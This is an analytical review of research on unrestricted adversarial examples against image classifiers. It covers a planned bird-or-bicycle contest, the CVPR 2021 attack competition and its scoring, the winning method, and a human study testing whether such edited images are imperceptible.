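Brown and colleagues designed their 2018 contest around telling birds from bicycles, which people can do reliably. Defenders would submit classifiers that could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers would get the complete code and weights and could submit any image. A single image that every judge called a bicycle and the classifier confidently called a bird would break the defence. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days, and the other half to attackers.

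At least three judges would see each image, and all of them had to answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object had to fill at least half of the image, with nothing hidden or cut off, and toys and drawings didn't count. A unanimity rule would have rejected about half of the images that Song's group showed to its five judges. Requiring unanimity discards some real adversarial examples, but it makes the remaining ones hard to dispute.

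Classifiers could abstain on any attack image. To stop them from abstaining on everything, the rules required each one to answer on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures without making a mistake. A classifier could still have won by recognising only typical birds and bicycles and abstaining on the rest. It would have avoided mistakes without getting any better at recognising unusual birds.

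New defences also had to resist every adversarial image from earlier rounds. Each classifier would therefore have been tested on human-checked images made to fool other classifiers, the transfer test that Dunn's and Wang's groups lacked. This would probably have understated transfer, though, because defenders could train on the old images.

The full contest apparently never opened. Brown and colleagues began with a warm-up of three fixed attacks: two kinds of perturbation, and a search over rotations and shifts. An undefended ResNet scored 1.6% and 4.0% against the perturbations and 92.2% against the rotations and shifts, counting only the 80% of images on which it was most confident. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% against all three. By April 2020, Brown and colleagues were checking that entry and preparing to launch the full contest.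 The contest's public code has not been updated since 17 September 2020, and there is no sign of a 90-day winner.

A perfect score in the warm-up is weak evidence of resistance to unrestricted attacks. Brown's group showed that a few lines of code stop both perturbation attacks without making the classifier any better. The code adds random noise to the image and rounds the classifier's output to 0 or 1. The warm-up also used only modified versions of pictures with known labels, so the judges never had to assess an image that an attacker had invented.

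### The CVPR 2021 contest

A second contest did run to the end. Alibaba's security group and Tsinghua University organised it for CVPR, a computer vision conference, and asked entrants to alter ImageNet photographs so that unknown classifiers would misclassify them. Alibaba Security's *CVPR-2021 AIC Phase VI Track2* (2021) lists 1,559 teams and $100,000 in prizes. The organisers' report, *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021), lists 3,007 submissions from around a hundred teams, so most registered teams probably never submitted anything.

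Teams had no access to the classifiers, but they could submit five times a day and see their scores on a leaderboard. After the first stage, the organisers switched to three larger classifiers. In the final stage, teams submitted their attack programs, and the organisers ran them on 5,000 photographs that no team had seen.

A machine scored the first two stages by multiplying the success rate by two measures of image quality. One was based on the Fréchet inception distance. The other, LPIPS, compares an altered photograph with its original using a neural network's internal features. The organisers included LPIPS to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures that classifiers already get wrong. This made sense for a contest about designing attacks, but LPIPS also penalised photographs like those in ImageNet-A and anything a GAN makes from scratch. "Unrestricted" here meant that the changes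 had no fixed limit, although large changes lowered the score.

People scored the final stage. For each photograph $x$ that fooled the classifier $f$, five judges compared the altered version with the original. The final score was

$$\sum_{x:\, f(x)\neq y} S_s(x)\,\frac{S_q(x)}{5}.$$

Here $S_s$ is 1 if a majority said the meaning had not changed, and 0 otherwise. $S_q$ is the judges' average rating of image quality, from 1 to 5. The organisers list the levels from best to worst, but higher numbers increase the score in their formula, so 5 must be the best. The highest possible score was 5,000.

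Dividing a team's score by the product of 1,000 and its success rate gives the average quality per successful image, counting images that changed meaning as zero. The table includes both the teams' published figures and figures calculated this way.

| Place | Success rate | Average quality | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| Fourth | 95% | 1.90 | 1,816 |
| Fifth | 78% | 2.30 | 1,805 |

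The fourth-placed team fooled the classifier far more often than the winner but lost because its images were rated poorly. A rating of 3 meant mediocre quality, and a rating of 2 meant a viewer couldn't recognise the object at a glance. The organisers don't report how many images the judges rejected because the meaning had changed, so the low average ratings could come from many poor images or from a smaller number of rejected ones.

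The judges also saw the original photograph beside the altered one, which may have helped them recognize objects they would have missed in the altered image alone. This check was therefore more lenient than the one Brown's group had planned, in which judges would see only the attacker's image.

### How the winning team chose the size of its changes

The winners describe their method in Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*. (This is not the Liu whose group tested transfer between ImageNet networks in 2016.) They added ordinary max-norm noise but chose a different bound for each photograph:

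1. Start with a bound of 4/255 and perturb the photograph to fool eight classifiers together.
2. Show the result to eight validation classifiers, which play no part in making the perturbation.
3. Stop if their combined probability for the true class is below 1%. Otherwise, raise the bound and try again, up to 64/255.

The validation classifiers stand in for the unknown target. Photographs that are easy to push across several decision boundaries get small perturbations, and only difficult photographs get large ones. In a separate test on one target, adapting the bound raised the transfer rate from 63.9% to 69.4% and lowered the harmonic mean of the bound over successful images from about 8.7/255 to 7.4/255. Liu and colleagues tuned both versions on that same target, so the transfer rates may be somewhat high.

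The method won a contest on unrestricted attacks, although it is really a perturbation attack. The fourth-placed team also tried many kinds of attack and settled on noise of up to 32/255 because it did better on the machine score. The results support the earlier finding that large perturbations made for several classifiers together transfer well. They don't show how well less restricted changes would have done under a different scoring rule.

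### SCOOTER's judges and rating scale

Many papers on unrestricted attacks say that people won't notice the changes. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 346 participants. Its definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires the changes to be hard to notice and, for simplicity, excludes images made from scratch, so it is much narrower than Song's or Dunn's.

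They recruited participants through Prolific, a service for paid online studies, and admitted only people who said they were fluent in English and not colour-blind. Participants first had to identify the digits in five colour-vision plates without a mistake, then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. In the first study, 128 people accepted the invitation and 74 produced usable ratings. Of the rest, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the picture-pair test, 5 failed later attention checks, and 16 dropped out or had technical problems.

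Each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 adversarial ones, one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more images were included to check that participants were paying attention. Three were badly corrupted photographs, and three contained text telling the participant which rating to choose.

The source classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The researchers selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly with high confidence, that showed only one ImageNet object and that had no visible editing.

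### Testing whether two sets of images look equally real

If an ordinary significance test finds no difference between two averages, they may be the same, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data show that its images look almost as real as photographs.

Let $\Delta$ be the average rating of the unaltered photographs minus that of the adversarial images. The two sets count as equivalent if

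$$-0.2 \le \Delta \le 0.2.$$

An attack passes only if one test rules out a $\Delta$ below −0.2 and another rules out a $\Delta$ above 0.2, both at the 5% level. The researchers based this margin on simulations in which they repeatedly drew random groups of 50 participants from the first three studies. A group's average rating of unaltered photographs could, by chance alone, differ from the overall average by almost 0.2.

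They tested six attacks that had full access to the source classifier: three that change colours (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF) and three that use diffusion models (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). In a seventh study, they added GA-DMI-FSA, a less restricted version of the CVPR winner's method. It changes the average and spread of an image's internal features, which mostly alters colour and texture, and has no access to the classifier it is meant to fool.

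| Attack | Success rate | Adversarial images | Unaltered photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

None of the seven attacks passed the equivalence test. Failing this test doesn't by itself prove that two sets differ, but even the smallest gap is five times the margin. The p-values for the upper limit are so close to 1 that the reverse test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would be significant for every attack.

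The unaltered photographs also scored lower in the studies of AdvPP, ACA and GA-DMI-FSA. People evidently start to doubt real photographs too when the fakes are more convincing. Participants in the AdvPP and ACA studies took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 or 19 in the first four studies.

The advertisement for the study read, "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and half of the pictures were adversarial. People who aren't looking for alterations would probably notice fewer. The choice of source classifier also matters, because fooling an adversarially trained network may take more visible changes than fooling an ordinary one. Fazlija's group acknowledges this but considers attacking a robust network a more realistic test. The results are strong evidence against the claim that these attacks are imperceptible in general, but some may be harder to spot when they attack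 an undefended classifier.

GA-DMI-FSA's 3.6% success rate looks surprisingly low compared with the winning team's own tests, in which the attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 from 80.3% to 47.8%. Fazlija used photographs that the ResNet-50 already labelled with high confidence, so most were probably far from its decision boundary, which could explain much of the difference.

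### Automatic scores in place of people

A study of one attack costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues also tried cheaper substitutes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, classified 89% to 95% of the adversarial images from four attacks as altered, but only 61% of those from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP.

Standard measures of image quality did worse. Taken together, they ranked NCF best of the six main attacks, although people found its images the most obviously altered. This may be partly a statistical artefact, because Fréchet distances tend to be higher for small sets of images and NCF produced by far the largest set. Measures that compare each altered picture with its original avoid that problem, but none of the 15 the researchers tried reliably tracked human ratings across the attacks. The 15 included LPIPS, which the CVPR organisers used in their machine score.

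### The same images on four other classifiers

Fazlija and colleagues also ran the images that had fooled the source through an ordinary ResNet-50 and three transformers. The table gives each classifier's accuracy, with the original photographs' labels counted as correct.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-L | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 98.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
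| SemAdv | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 93.1% |
| cAdv | 74.5% | 88.1% | 87.4% | 79.2% |
| NCF | 65.6% | 91.6% | 91.4% | 84.7% |
| DiffAttack | 52.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% | 61.2% |
| AdvPP | 85.5% | 91.3% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| ACA | 26.6% | 34.8% | 36.3% | 30.4% |

Taken at face value, the transfer rates are very high for ACA, at 64% to 73%, and very low for SemAdv. The ordinary ResNet-50 is the easiest target for five of the six attacks. This could be because it shares the source model's architecture, or because it is older and generally less accurate than the transformers.

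An image's human ratings hardly predicted how many of the four classifiers it would fool, with rank correlations ranging from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. Fazlija's group concludes that fooling people and fooling several classifiers are largely separate goals. The evidence is weaker for NCF, DiffAttack and ACA, because their images received only about two ratings each on average, and a moderate correlation would not show up in such noisy scores. SemAdv and AdvPP had around nine or ten ratings per image, and their correlations were also close to zero.

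### Noticing a change and naming the object

The participants rated whether a picture looked altered, but nobody asked them what it showed. The accuracies above therefore depend on labels that no participant confirmed, although Fazlija's definition requires people to give the altered image its original label.

The two questions can have opposite answers. If a photograph of a lizard is tinted bright red, people can easily tell that it has been altered and that it still shows a lizard. If an attack replaced that photograph with a flawless one of a frog, the new image could pass the equivalence test, even though a classifier that labeled it "frog" would be right.

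NCF is close to the first case. Its images had the lowest ratings for realism, yet for 96% of the images that participants rated, at least one of the four extra classifiers still gave the original label. With 1,000 classes, a classifier is unlikely to pick the original label by chance, so nearly all of these images probably still show the original object. If so, the classifiers' errors on them are real failures, even though people can see the editing at once.

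ACA's results are harder to interpret. People found its images more realistic than NCF's, but all four classifiers misclassified 53% of them. Fazlija and colleagues describe the images as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. The 53% could be failures that the classifiers share, pictures in which the object is no longer recognisable, or a mixture. The images are public, so anyone could test this by asking people what they see in them without showing the originals.
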